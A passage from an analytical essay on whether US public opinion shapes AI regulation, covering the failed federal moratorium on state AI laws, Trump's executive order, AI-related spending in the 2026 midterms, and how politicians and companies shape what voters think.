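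The lopsided vote makes senators look more united than they were. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it. State officials, including Republican governors who did not want Washington to take away their powers, had also lobbied hard against it. Senators may have listened to them more than to polls. The vote is consistent with public influence, but the public and the governors wanted the same result, so the vote alone cannot show how much either influenced senators.

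Republican leaders tried again later that year, when they considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. Public Citizen lists a November 2025 poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, in which 57% of voters opposed adding it and 19% were in favour. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed and 25% in favour.

Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Trump then signed an executive order telling Sacks and the White House science office to propose a national framework to Congress that would put only a minimal burden on AI companies. The order also set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the White House published its framework in March 2026, asking Congress to override state AI laws.

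The administration kept pursuing a policy that most voters opposed and Congress had twice failed to pass. The public had an advantage both times because it wanted Congress to leave state laws alone, and blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Supporters of compulsory review before release have a harder task because they need Congress to act.

Semafor reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for state-level regulation, and that the White House had agreed to let it do so despite Trump's order. Support from a large developer, as well as from voters, can therefore help state rules survive.

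### The 2026 midterm elections

Both sides of the debate raised large sums for the midterms. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry's side had about five times as much money in these early figures, which do not cover the whole campaign.

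The number of winning candidates a side backed is a poor measure of its influence, because a committee that gives money to popular incumbents will have an excellent record without changing any votes. Gilens and Page similarly argue that a lobbying group's success rate means little if the group takes positions it already expects to win. The best evidence would come from primaries in which two candidates from the same party disagreed about AI but were otherwise alike. Even then, a committee might run advertisements about immigration or prices, in which case the result would reflect the committee's spending more than voters' views on AI.

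Democrats won a majority in November after their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to make AI regulation a top priority, but this doesn't show that AI won them the election. Far more voters were worried about the cost of living than about AI, and the president's party usually loses House seats in midterms. The Associated Press and NORC had also found the parties almost level on AI in September, so few voters had a reason to switch parties over it.

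Jeffries' promise is better evidence that politicians are taking notice of public opinion. Party leaders choose priorities they think will help them, or at least do no harm, and by September polls showed strong support for AI rules. But a promise is easy to make, and members of the new Congress, which first meets in January 2027, have not yet had to choose between what most voters want and what donors or the president will accept.

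A bill giving the government power to delay a release would be a good test of whether public opinion shapes AI policy. Legislators could instead pass only a milder measure, such as requiring transparency reports, which many AI companies already publish. They could then claim to have followed public opinion while leaving release decisions to the companies.

### How politicians and companies influence the public

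Public opinion also depends partly on what politicians, experts and companies tell people. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that television news content accounted for a large share of the changes in Americans' policy preferences between surveys. News commentators, experts and popular presidents tended to move people towards their own views. Unpopular presidents did not, and interest groups tended to move people away from theirs.

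Television networks matter less than they did then, but the findings suggest that Trump would struggle to persuade the whole country that AI needs few rules, since most adults disapproved of how he handled AI. Party cues can still change the views of his supporters and opponents, as pollsters found when their questions named Bernie Sanders or Nancy Pelosi.

People have reason to treat AI companies as both experts and interest groups. Anthropic knew more about Mythos than anyone outside the company, but it also had a product to sell. Its warnings in April had no obvious lasting effect on public opinion, since the share of people who thought AI was moving too quickly was almost the same in September as in February. The warnings seem to have affected officials more, since the White House began working on its order after Mythos appeared.

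If companies or politicians can change what the public wants, a match between opinion and policy is weaker evidence of democratic control. A president could persuade voters to accept a voluntary system and then point to polls showing they support it. In Wlezien's thermostat model, the government would be changing the public's preferred policy instead of the policy itself. The available polls do not suggest that this has happened with AI, because most people still want stricter rules than Trump has offered.

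Campaigners also use polls to influence politicians. On 22 May, the day after Trump cancelled the signing, the Future of Life Institute released a survey of Republican voters. According to Kahn, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. The survey gave supporters of the order a new argument in the eleven days before Trump signed one. If the survey reached Trump, he heard about public opinion from a group that wanted him to regulate AI. He had likewise heard about the dangers of regulation from people who opposed it.
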